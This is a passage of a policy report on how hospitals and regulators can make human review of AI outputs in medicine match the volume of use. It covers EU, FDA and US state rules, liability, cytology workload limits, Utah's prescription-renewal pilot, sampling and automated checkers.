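Support could reasonably include time, since a doctor who has one hour for two hours of checking is arguably not supported, whatever their training. But the Act doesn't define "support", and Article 26 leaves each organisation free to organise its own resources. Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two people must usually confirm a match in those cases, but no similar rule applies to medicine.

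Neither article binds hospitals yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Legislators delayed the duties because they wanted technical standards and other support to be ready first (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*).

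The later date applies to most AI in medical devices, such as a tool that reads CT scans. Emergency triage systems are on the stand-alone list, so hospitals may have to comply eight months earlier for those. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk, in which case neither article would cover it. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the amendments include a mechanism for sector-specific relief, so the duties for medical devices could change again.

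### Federal rules and accreditation in the United States

Under a 2016 US statute, decision-support software for clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption.

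The FDA explains this exemption in its guidance on decision support. In the 2022 version, it reasoned that software for time-critical decisions should not qualify, partly because clinicians would be unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. In January 2026, the agency relaxed parts of the guidance, including for some software that gives a single recommendation. The independent review condition still applies because it comes from the statute.

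The FDA therefore takes time into account when it classifies a product, but doesn't require hospitals to give doctors time for review. This makes the exemption weakest as a safeguard in the busiest hospitals. A product can be exempt from regulation because a doctor could review its reasoning, and then be used in a hospital where doctors have ten seconds to do so.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Such a framework would not help with software outside the agency's authority. No national policy guides the development and adoption of AI that isn't a medical device, according to the Minnesota Medical Association (2026).

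Other federal rules fill some of the gaps. Conteh and colleagues describe a rule that requires transparency disclosures for predictive decision support in certified health software, which could help reviewers learn a tool's weaknesses. An AMA summary of federal policy describes an anti-discrimination rule that requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. This rule adds to physicians' work, again without setting aside time for it.

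Hospitals also follow the standards of accreditors. The largest in the United States is the Joint Commission, which published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and staff training. It is voluntary, and the two organisations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. A hospital could use the guidance to decide what its monitoring team should do, but would have to work out for itself how many people to hire.

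### State laws that require a clinician's review

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issues must make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation.

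A case from before California's law suggests why requiring a doctor to make the decision may not be enough. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine claims and didn't stop patients from getting care. A doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so review at that speed would probably break the California law. It would be much harder to tell whether a review of 30 or 60 seconds broke the law, because it sets no minimum review time.

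Texas's SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all the records created with it, to a standard set by the state's medical board, and to tell patients that they use AI. If a clinic doubles the number of AI-generated records, its practitioners must review twice as many, but the clinic has no matching duty to give them more time.

| Rule | Must a person review? | Competence and support | Time or staff | Status in December 2026 |
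|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Someone must oversee the system, but not necessarily check each output | Competence, training, authority and support | No amount for health care | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA guidance on decision support | No, but exempt software must make review possible | No requirement for hospitals | None | Revised in January 2026, not binding |
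| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | No general rule for each output | Recommends training and governance | None | Voluntary |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, before an insurer refuses care as unnecessary | Licensed and clinically competent | None | In force |
| Texas SB 1188 | Yes, for records created with AI in diagnosis | Licensed practitioner | None | In force |

### Who is liable when a reviewer misses an error

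When no rule sets how much time a review must get, the consequences of too little time tend to fall on the reviewer. Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, said in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that health care providers in most US states are liable if they are using an AI tool when a patient is harmed. He described a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and answer for their mistakes.

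Contracts can protect developers from liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause may be reasonable if the doctor had the time and information to decide, but it is much less so if the doctor's approval of the tool's output was a formality.

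*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes an issue brief, published on 29 October 2026, in which the AMA instead divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticises contract clauses that protect vendors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians can't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. Toro-Tobon and colleagues make a similar complaint, that current policy shifts responsibility from developers to doctors.

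In November, Bettelheim reports, the AMA turned this into a demand for federal and state laws that would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that resulted.

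One of the AMA's examples is an AI system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check the data the system used. More review time wouldn't help much in that case, so it makes sense to hold the people who control the data responsible.

The case for protecting physicians is weaker when a careful check would have caught the error. A physician who faces no liability has one less reason to read the draft. The meaning of "as intended" is also unclear. If the vendor's instructions call for a full check of every note, and the clinic allows half the time needed, the physician can't follow the instructions and might lose the protection. None of the AMA's proposals, as Bettelheim reports them, would require a minimum review time. But making hospitals liable for the tools they impose would give them a financial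 reason to provide enough time, since they control the schedule.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, because flaws in an opaque system are hard to find from outside. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals, AdvaMed and the AMA, which represents physicians, all favour rules that would limit the burden on those they represent. That doesn't make their proposals wrong, but a law based on only one of them would probably need changes.

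State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, have been stricter with physicians. The AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld told Law360 that the principles of the boards' national federation would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools. The AMA prefers shared liability. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, was also surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

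The public may agree with the boards. An article by Christopher Myers and two co-authors, summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, cites research in which people saw physicians as more liable for bad outcomes involving AI than hospitals, vendors or regulators. Physicians can't protect themselves simply by overriding the AI more often, because they would then reject more good advice.

Some developers may accept part of the liability as their products do more without a clinician. Anderson said that Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions in Utah, has malpractice insurance and that Utah was considering shared liability.

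### The daily limit on cervical smears

Screening cervical smears is repetitive work in which most slides are normal and a missed abnormality can be fatal. In 1988, after newspaper reports that overworked screeners were missing cancers, Congress passed a law that led to federal workload limits. The current rule is 42 CFR 493.1274.

Nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and those 100 must take at least eight hours. This works out at 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes a slide. For anyone who screens for less than eight hours, the limit is

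maximum slides = hours spent screening × 100/8

so a screener who spends two hours of the day on other duties may examine only 75. The limit applies to the person rather than the laboratory, which means that someone with two jobs can't screen 100 slides at each. Laboratories have to record how many slides each person examines and for how many hours.

Under the rule, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a performance target. Each screener also has an individual limit, which may be lower. A supervisor sets this limit by rechecking 10% of the cases the screener called negative and comparing the screener's reading of certain slides with the supervisor's own. The supervisor must reassess it at least every six months.

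States can set stricter limits. A draft of revised standards from New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) would set a limit of 80 gynaecological slides in a working day of at least eight hours, or six minutes a slide. It also suggests that laboratories consider the views of supervisors and the pathologists who do the work when setting limits.

Inspectors enforce the federal rule. In one case, they cited a laboratory for failing to set and reassess individual limits and for failing to reduce them for people who screened for less than eight hours. Inspectors can find such failures in the laboratory's records without judging whether each slide got enough attention.

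### How computer assistance changed the count

Computer-assisted screening made it harder to say what counts as one slide. An imaging system scans the slide and picks out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. The screener looks at those areas and examines the whole slide only if something seems wrong.

The FDA approved the first such system, the ThinPrep imager, in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. A competitor, FocalPoint, came out five years later with a limit of 170. These totals included slides the screener had to examine in full, so a screener with many difficult slides could have far more work than one with the same number of easy ones.

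Regulators later clarified the counting by giving slides different weights. A slide counts as 0.5 if the screener looks only at the areas the computer selected, 1 if they examine the whole slide by hand, and 1.5 if they do both. The weighted total can't exceed 100.

Suppose a screener works a full eight hours and examines 135 slides:

| Type of review | Slides | Weight | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
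| Computer-selected areas only | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Selected areas, then the whole slide | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Whole slide by hand, without the computer | 15 | 1.0 | 15 |
| Total | 135 | | 95 |

The screener is within the limit and could screen five more slides by hand. If they had worked for only six hours, the limit would be 75 slides and they would be well over it. Neither day would have exceeded a simple cap of 200 slides, or 150 for six hours.

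### Does the limit protect accuracy?

No trial seems to have compared screeners working with and without the 100-slide cap, so the evidence for that exact number is weak. There is better evidence that the higher limits for computer-assisted screening were too generous. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) studied the ThinPrep imager and found that screeners became significantly less accurate when they examined more than 100 slides a day, half the approved maximum. Levi and colleagues (2012) found a similar problem with FocalPoint.

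In 2013, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using these systems limit each screener to an average of 70 slides a day and at most seven hours of screening a day, with breaks. So for several years, a laboratory could have complied with the official limit, and cited it as evidence that its workload was safe, while working its screeners at more than twice the rate experts later recommended.

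The individual limits are probably a better safeguard than the cap because they depend on how many abnormalities a screener misses, but a small recheck measures this imprecisely. If 1% of the slides a screener calls negative are abnormal and the supervisor rechecks 300 of them, the supervisor should expect to find about three mistakes. Chance alone could easily make that one or five, so a recheck of this size can identify a very poor screener but not a slight decline in accuracy.

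### How many operations one anaesthetist can supervise

In many US hospitals, an anaesthetist supervises several operations at once while a nurse anaesthetist or other trained professional stays with each patient. Medicare pays the anaesthetist for "medical direction" only if they direct at most four operations at a time, take part in the most demanding stages, check on each patient frequently and remain available for emergencies. The rule does not prohibit supervising more than four operations, but Medicare pays less when an anaesthetist does so.

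Burns, Saager and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, tested whether the number of overlapping operations an anaesthetist covers is linked to patient deaths and complications. They used records of major inpatient surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They used anaesthetists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each was covering during a patient's surgery. They then matched patients on their health, type of operation and hospital, which left 578,815 patients for analysis.

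| Operations covered at once | Patients | Died or had a major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The remaining 48,555 patients had an anaesthetist who covered only their operation. Both increases in the table were statistically significant. Covering three to four operations, rather than up to two, was associated with about one more death or major complication for every 145 patients. The study was observational, and matching can't remove unrecorded differences. Hospitals where anaesthetists covered more operations may also have been short of other staff.

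If the association is causal, patients face a higher risk even when their hospital stays within Medicare's limit of four. Four may still be the right limit, though. A hospital with 12 operating theatres needs three anaesthetists if each covers four, and six if each covers two. If it can't hire three more, it has to close half its theatres, and patients who wait months for surgery can also come to harm.

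A ratio is also a poor guide to how often several people will need help at once. Epstein and Dexter (2012) used a year of records from one hospital to estimate how often an anaesthetist would be needed in two places at once during critical parts of operations. This would happen on about 35% of days if each anaesthetist covered two theatres, and on 99% if each covered three. A major cause was that the first operations of the day all start at about the same time. AI review can have the same problem when many cases arrive together, as on a busy Monday.

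### What a limit on AI review could copy

The most useful idea in the cytology rule is to weight the work. In the hypothetical ten-physician clinic, a note takes 4.5 minutes to check and a reply to a patient takes one, so if a note counts as 1 unit, a reply counts as about 0.22. Each physician's notes and replies add up to 26.7 units a day, but their hour of review time is enough for only 13.3. With a cap on units, an inspector could see the clinic's coverage ratio of 0.5 in its records.

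Limits on AI review could also depend on each reviewer's accuracy, as they do in the cytology rule. A clinic could recheck a sample of the outputs each reviewer approved and lower the limit for anyone who missed too many errors. It should count outputs from all of a physician's AI tools together, just as the cytology rule counts slides from all of a screener's jobs. Otherwise, reasonable limits set separately by five departments could still add up to five hours of checking for one physician.

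The numbers themselves don't carry over to reviewing AI output. Slides are fairly uniform, but a note can be a routine follow-up or the summary of a three-week hospital stay. Screeners can spend a whole day on slides, while physicians usually check drafts between patients. The anaesthetist's ratio depends on each patient having a trained professional beside them who can call for help. An AI tool may not detect its own mistakes, so the ratio isn't evidence that one doctor can safely supervise four AI tools.

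A laboratory that reaches the limit can usually leave its remaining slides until the next day or send them elsewhere, but sepsis alerts and some messages from patients can't wait. If a clinic switches off the AI scribe once a physician reaches the limit, the physician has to write the remaining notes without it, which may take longer than checking drafts and cause other errors. If the clinic leaves the scribe on, the physician may sign the extra notes without reading them or stop recording them as AI-drafted.

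A legal cap on AI review would be premature while so few studies have measured how accuracy changes with workload. Requiring hospitals to record how many AI outputs each reviewer checks, and how much time they have, would be easier to justify. Hospitals already log much of this information, and regulators would need it to choose a sensible limit later. The records would also make it harder for a hospital to claim that a physician had properly reviewed 50 outputs when the physician had only ten minutes.

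## Ways to match oversight to the scale of use

A clinic whose reviewers are short of time can give them more time, use the AI less, or decide which outputs to leave unchecked. It can also use software for some of the checking, or choose systems that are safe enough to need little checking. These remedies help meet the condition V × L ≤ C by lowering the number of outputs that need review (V), shortening the time each one takes (L), or adding reviewer time (C).

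### More time for reviewers

In the hypothetical ten-physician clinic, each physician needs 120 minutes a day for review but has only 60. The obvious remedy is for the clinic to block out another hour of each physician's daily schedule as protected review time.

One way to free that hour is to schedule fewer visits. Suppose a visit takes 20 minutes and the clinic cuts each physician's day from 20 visits to 17. This frees 60 minutes and leaves three fewer notes to review, so the physician has 120 minutes for 106.5 minutes of review. The coverage ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.13. Cutting only two visits would raise it to 0.90.

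The clinic would then see 30 fewer patients a day. In the earlier example, its physicians missed six errors a day when short of time and two when they had enough, so the clinic would give up 30 visits a day to catch about four more errors. That may be a good trade if the errors are wrong doses, but if most are clumsy sentences, the patients who can't get an appointment will probably lose more than anyone gains from the extra review.

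The clinic could instead keep the same number of visits and pay other people to review. It needs ten more hours of review a day, or one and a quarter eight-hour shifts. A pharmacist can check the dose in a draft reply without having met the patient. Notes are harder to hand over, because a reviewer who wasn't in the room has to read up on the patient or listen to the recording. Reviewers can find problems, as the coders at UW Health did, but the hospital couldn't sustain the hours this took.

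Studies of AI scribes, such as Rotenstein's, suggest that scribes could free a little of the time needed for review. If a clinic set aside for review the roughly 16 minutes that a scribe saves in a day of appointments, a physician could properly check three or four more notes. These studies can't show whether protected review time helps reviewers find errors.

Some evidence from patent offices suggests that time per item matters. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Promotion may also change other parts of the job, but this research comes closer to testing the effect of review time than a comparison of busy and quiet offices would.

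Extra time won't help reviewers who trust the AI too much, as some people in the heart-sound experiment did. A clinic can test whether its extra hour helps by planting known errors before and after the change and comparing how many reviewers catch. A trial could do the same on a larger scale, giving protected time to some clinics and not others.

### Releasing a tool in stages

A hospital can also start with a few patients and check every output, then expand only if the results are good and it has enough reviewers for the next stage. UW Health found its template problem while only 20 clinicians were using the scribe, before the larger trial began.

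Utah is trying this with Doctronic's prescription renewals. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system looks up the prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

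The three stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| Phase | Renewals that physicians review | When they review them |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives them |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5% to 10% each month | Afterwards |

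Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers for the first two phases. But Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so that would mean at least 2,250 reviews.

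The difference matters because the list covers 191 drugs, so 250 patients would average 1.3 per drug. The drugs range from vitamin D to apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. A good overall result could come mostly from common blood pressure pills and reveal little about the riskier drugs.

### What has happened in Utah

The pilot began in January 2026. About three months later, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

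In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before each new phase. In July, the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

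Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah was still in phase one seven months after launch. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

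The 97% figure is probably too high, because second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. They would presumably have objected to some of the renewals that the first physician had approved. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent review.

Doctronic's data from before launch showed that its AI matched doctors' prescribing more than 99% of the time, according to Axios. The agreement cites a similar figure from 500 urgent-care consultations, which are a different task from renewals. Relying on that figure and skipping the first phase would have been a mistake.

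Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined a renewal. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but it would change the system the physicians had been testing, so they would need to review a new batch of renewals before the pilot moved to its next stage.

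The agreement lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The state could therefore move to phase two if physicians agree 91% of the time, or stay in phase one if they agree 97% of the time. A hospital that releases a tool in stages should choose its pass mark before it sees the results, when there is less pressure to expand.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone planned. Doctronic's pilot has been slow to expand, but Utah's programme has grown. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. In its *Healthcare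 AI* slides, the State of Utah asks the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

Limiting the number of patients for each tool doesn't limit the total number across all tools. If 40 companies each had 250 patients in phase one, physicians would have to review renewals or other decisions for 10,000 patients, and the state would have 40 sets of monthly reports to read. A hospital with many tools should check that it has enough staff to oversee all of them before it expands the use of any one.

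### Checking the riskiest outputs first

Reviewers who can't check everything can start with the outputs most likely to cause harm. IHI reports that many organisations are sorting their AI tools into risk tiers and reviewing the higher tiers more often and with more detailed measures. A tool that influences the treatment of very ill patients gets much closer monitoring than one that schedules appointments. IHI also recommends that hospitals decide in advance which results will make them reconsider whether to keep a tool.

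A clinic can sort individual outputs in the same way. Suppose the ten-physician clinic puts any draft that mentions a drug change or a new symptom in its top tier. This tier accounts for a fifth of the review work and contains six of the day's ten errors. Each physician checks all of their top-tier drafts in 24 minutes and has 36 minutes left for the other 96 minutes of work. If physicians catch 80% of the errors in whatever they check, they catch six a day, compared with four if they checked a random half of the outputs.

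Tiered review works only if drafts are sorted into the right tiers. A system that sorted them by how serious they sounded might have put the reply about a child's "stomach bug" in Biro's study in the lowest tier. To find such mistakes, a clinic has to keep checking some of the drafts it considers safe.

The best evidence for risk-based review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

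| Measure | AI-supported reading compared with double reading |
|---|---|
| Reading workload | 44% lower |
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | Significantly higher than the 73.8% with double reading |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% in both groups |
| Interval cancers | 12% fewer, but the trial showed only that the rate was no worse |

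The first two results appeared in earlier reports of the trial, which AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises. The others come from the final paper by Gommers and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and summaries by epocrates and ecancer give details.

If workload means the number of readings, a 44% cut implies that about 88% of the mammograms had one reader and 12% had two. Double reading for every woman in the AI group would have taken about 106,000 readings, so radiologists did about 47,000 fewer. They didn't necessarily save 44% of their time, since some readings take longer than others.

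Interval cancers are those that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Their rate is an important test because a programme can find more cancers at screening just by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. If the single readers had been missing dangerous cancers, more women should have had interval cancers. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The 12% difference is encouraging but doesn't prove that AI prevents interval cancers.

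MASAI tested the risk scores and the marks on the images together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports going from two readers to one but not removing radiologists entirely. Countries where one radiologist already reads each mammogram have no second reading to cut.

### Checking a random sample

A hospital can also check outputs at random to find out how often a tool is wrong. If a share p of outputs contain an error and reviewers check n of them, then

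chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of outputs are wrong, reviewers need to check 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At five minutes each, this takes about 25 hours.

| Share of outputs with an error | Sample needed | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

The number of outputs that reviewers need to check rises only slightly as the total grows. If 1% of outputs contain an error, reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking 258 outputs out of 1,000, 294 out of 10,000, or 299 out of a million. Sampling is therefore one of the few kinds of review that a hospital can keep up when a tool becomes very widely used.

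The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. Reviewers who missed two-thirds of errors, like the physicians in Biro's study, would need to check about 900 outputs, which would take 75 hours. It is better to assign sampling to a few people with time, expertise and access to the patient's record than to add it to a busy clinician's day.

If the reviewers find no errors in 299 outputs, the hospital can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If they find three, the rate is probably between 0.2% and 3%, which is too wide a range to show whether an update has made the tool slightly worse.

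Each group of patients or type of output also needs its own sample. A tool could be wrong 1% of the time overall but 10% of the time for children, and a sample of 299 might include only a few children. To look for a 1% error rate in each of the nine drug classes in Utah, physicians would have to spend about 224 hours reviewing 2,691 renewals.

In phase three of the Utah pilot, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals instead of a fixed number. If Doctronic processed 1,000 renewals a month, they would check 50 to 100. If 1% of renewals were wrong, they would have a 39% to 63% chance of seeing an error in any given month. At 100,000 renewals a month, they would check 5,000 to 10,000, far more than they need to detect the same overall error rate. A fixed minimum for each class of drug would work better at both volumes.

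Rare errors could also get through the earlier phases. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and each patient has one renewal, physicians have a 22% chance of seeing a dangerous one among the first 250 patients. By the end of phase two, the chance rises to 71%.

Sampling does almost nothing to protect patients whose outputs nobody checks. Suppose a tool produces 100,000 outputs a month and 1,000 are wrong. A sample of 299 will catch about three errors and miss about 997. The hospital can use these findings to fix the tool or search for other patients with the same problem, but some patients may already have been harmed. Sampling monitors the tool's overall performance, so it's a poor substitute for reviewing every case when a single error could kill someone.

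### Using software to check AI output

Software can check every output, however many there are. Doctronic's agreement provides for an "LLM as a judge", a language model that reviews all the system's conversations with patients. Simpler software can also help. Before renewing a prescription, Doctronic checks the national database for a more recent one and passes the case to a physician if the dose or schedule has changed.

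The database check is valuable because it brings in information that the first system may not have. A language model that is given only the finished note can't detect that the note left out the patient's mention of chest pain, but it might if it can compare the note with the recording. Two models may also have learned the same mistake, such as outdated vaccine guidance, in which case the second will approve the first one's advice based on it.

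How much a checker helps depends on how many errors it finds, how many false alarms it raises, and what physicians do with the outputs it doesn't flag. Suppose the ten-physician clinic installs a checker that wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. A good checker flags eight of the day's ten errors, while a poor one, which misses many of the same problems as the AI it checks, flags three. Physicians have 600 minutes in total for review, take 2.4 minutes per output on average, and catch 80% of the errors in what they read.

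| What the physicians read | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| No checker, a random half of the outputs | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Good checker, flagged outputs only | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Good checker, flagged outputs and as many others as they have time for | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Poor checker, flagged outputs only | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Poor checker, flagged outputs and as many others as they have time for | 4.9 | 5.1 |

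With the good checker, physicians can read all the flagged outputs in 137 minutes and still catch more errors than they did in 600 minutes without it. They do worse than before if they use the poor checker and stop reading the outputs it clears. A clinic can't tell which checker it has from the number of flags alone, because the two flag almost the same number of outputs, 57 and 52 a day.

Even with the good checker, only one flag in seven is right, so physicians may start dismissing flags without much thought, as nurses do with alarms. A flag that points to a particular sentence and explains the problem would be quicker to deal with than one that only marks the whole note as suspicious.

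Naito objects that an automated checker can be wrong, so it needs checking too. Otherwise, a person accountable for the output would be relying on software that nobody has verified. This is a good argument against trusting an untested checker, but people don't have to repeat all of its work. They can review a random sample of the outputs it cleared to estimate how many errors it missed. UW Health tested its language model against professional coders in a similar way.

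A clinic should repeat this test after each update to the AI or the checker, especially if both come from the same vendor. An update could give them a new shared blind spot, and the number of flags might fall while errors rise.

### Systems that don't need constant clinician review

Price thinks regulators should eventually stop relying on clinicians to catch AI errors. He argues that clinicians lack the time and expertise, and that automation bias would remain a problem even if medical schools taught them more about AI. A rule that depends on their review therefore provides less safety than it appears to. It also makes AI least useful in places with few clinicians, where patients may need it most.

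According to The Regulatory Review, Price would for now give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants developers to design some systems to work safely in places with little medical expertise, and to test them for this. The FDA and medical organisations would evaluate how well a system performs with minimal help from clinicians. After the system went on sale, experts would audit random samples of its work.

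Utah is a reasonable place to try this. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a report that all but five of the state's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least some areas. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped AI could cut costs and increase access in low-risk parts of medicine. Without an AI renewal, a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. A fair test should compare the AI with the care such patients actually get, as well as with a careful physician.

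The American College of Physicians opposes letting AI approve prescription renewals without a physician's review at the time, arguing that renewals are often less simple than they look. A request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse or needs a blood test. Doctronic's system asks about new symptoms and recent tests, but a patient may not know which changes matter, and the chatbot can't examine the patient for signs such as swollen ankles.

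There is little evidence so far that systems can meet Price's standard. Lunde found that very few AI devices have studies of patient outcomes, and in MASAI a radiologist read every mammogram. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, physicians approve every renewal before the patient gets it, so the results can show whether physicians agree with the AI, but not what happens to patients when it acts alone.

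Places with few clinicians may also have few people to handle the cases the AI refers to humans. Experts elsewhere could do the random audits, but they would need a separate sample for each kind of setting, because the pneumonia algorithm that Price describes failed when it was used in new hospitals. A small rural clinic might not have enough cases for its own sample.

Some of the physicians' review load may shift to pharmacists if pharmacists have to check AI renewals more closely. The Utah agreement describes pharmacists as an extra layer of oversight because they can refer any AI renewal to a physician, but Doctronic's proposal describes them as overburdened.

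Accountability is a separate problem. John Whyte, the head of the AMA, told Fortune that medicine involves judgement, context and accountability as well as finding an answer. In the later phases of the pilot, a Doctronic physician will be the listed prescriber even when the AI decides alone, according to Drug Topics (2026). The state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline physicians just for being named on these prescriptions. The pilot's design therefore means a patient could have a prescription in the name of a physician who never saw the request.

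Naming the AI and the company responsible for it would be more honest than having a physician sign without reading. A company can be accountable without someone checking each case, just as it can be liable for a faulty product without having inspected every unit. The Utah agreement preserves patients' right to seek compensation from Doctronic, and the company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. This doesn't fully answer Parsons and Rodman, who want a person to weigh each patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the outcome, though a physician who signs without reading doesn't do that either.

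Price's approach seems most reasonable for narrow, common tasks where mistakes are reversible and patients can easily reach a clinician. Renewing a vitamin D prescription fits this description better than renewing apixaban, although both are on Utah's list.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | Outputs needing review (V) | Time per output (L) | Reviewer time (C) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
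| Protected time | No change | No change | Rises | Reviewers may still trust the AI too much |
| Paid reviewers | No change | May rise if they didn't see the patient | Rises | Cost |
| Fewer patients per clinician | Falls | No change | Rises | Patients wait longer for care |
| Staged release | Grows only when staff are ready | No change | Gives the hospital time to hire | Pressure to expand, and rare errors may not appear early |
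| Review by risk | Falls | May rise, because the remaining cases are harder | No change | Errors in outputs that look safe |
| Random sampling | Falls to a fixed number | May rise, because reviewers check more deeply | No change | Little protection for other patients |
| Automated checking | Falls if people read fewer of the cleared outputs | Falls if flags show where to look | Some goes to testing the checker | Shared blind spots and false alarms |
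| Systems designed to work alone | Falls to audits and referred cases | Depends on the case | Some moves to testing and monitoring | Little evidence, and unclear accountability |

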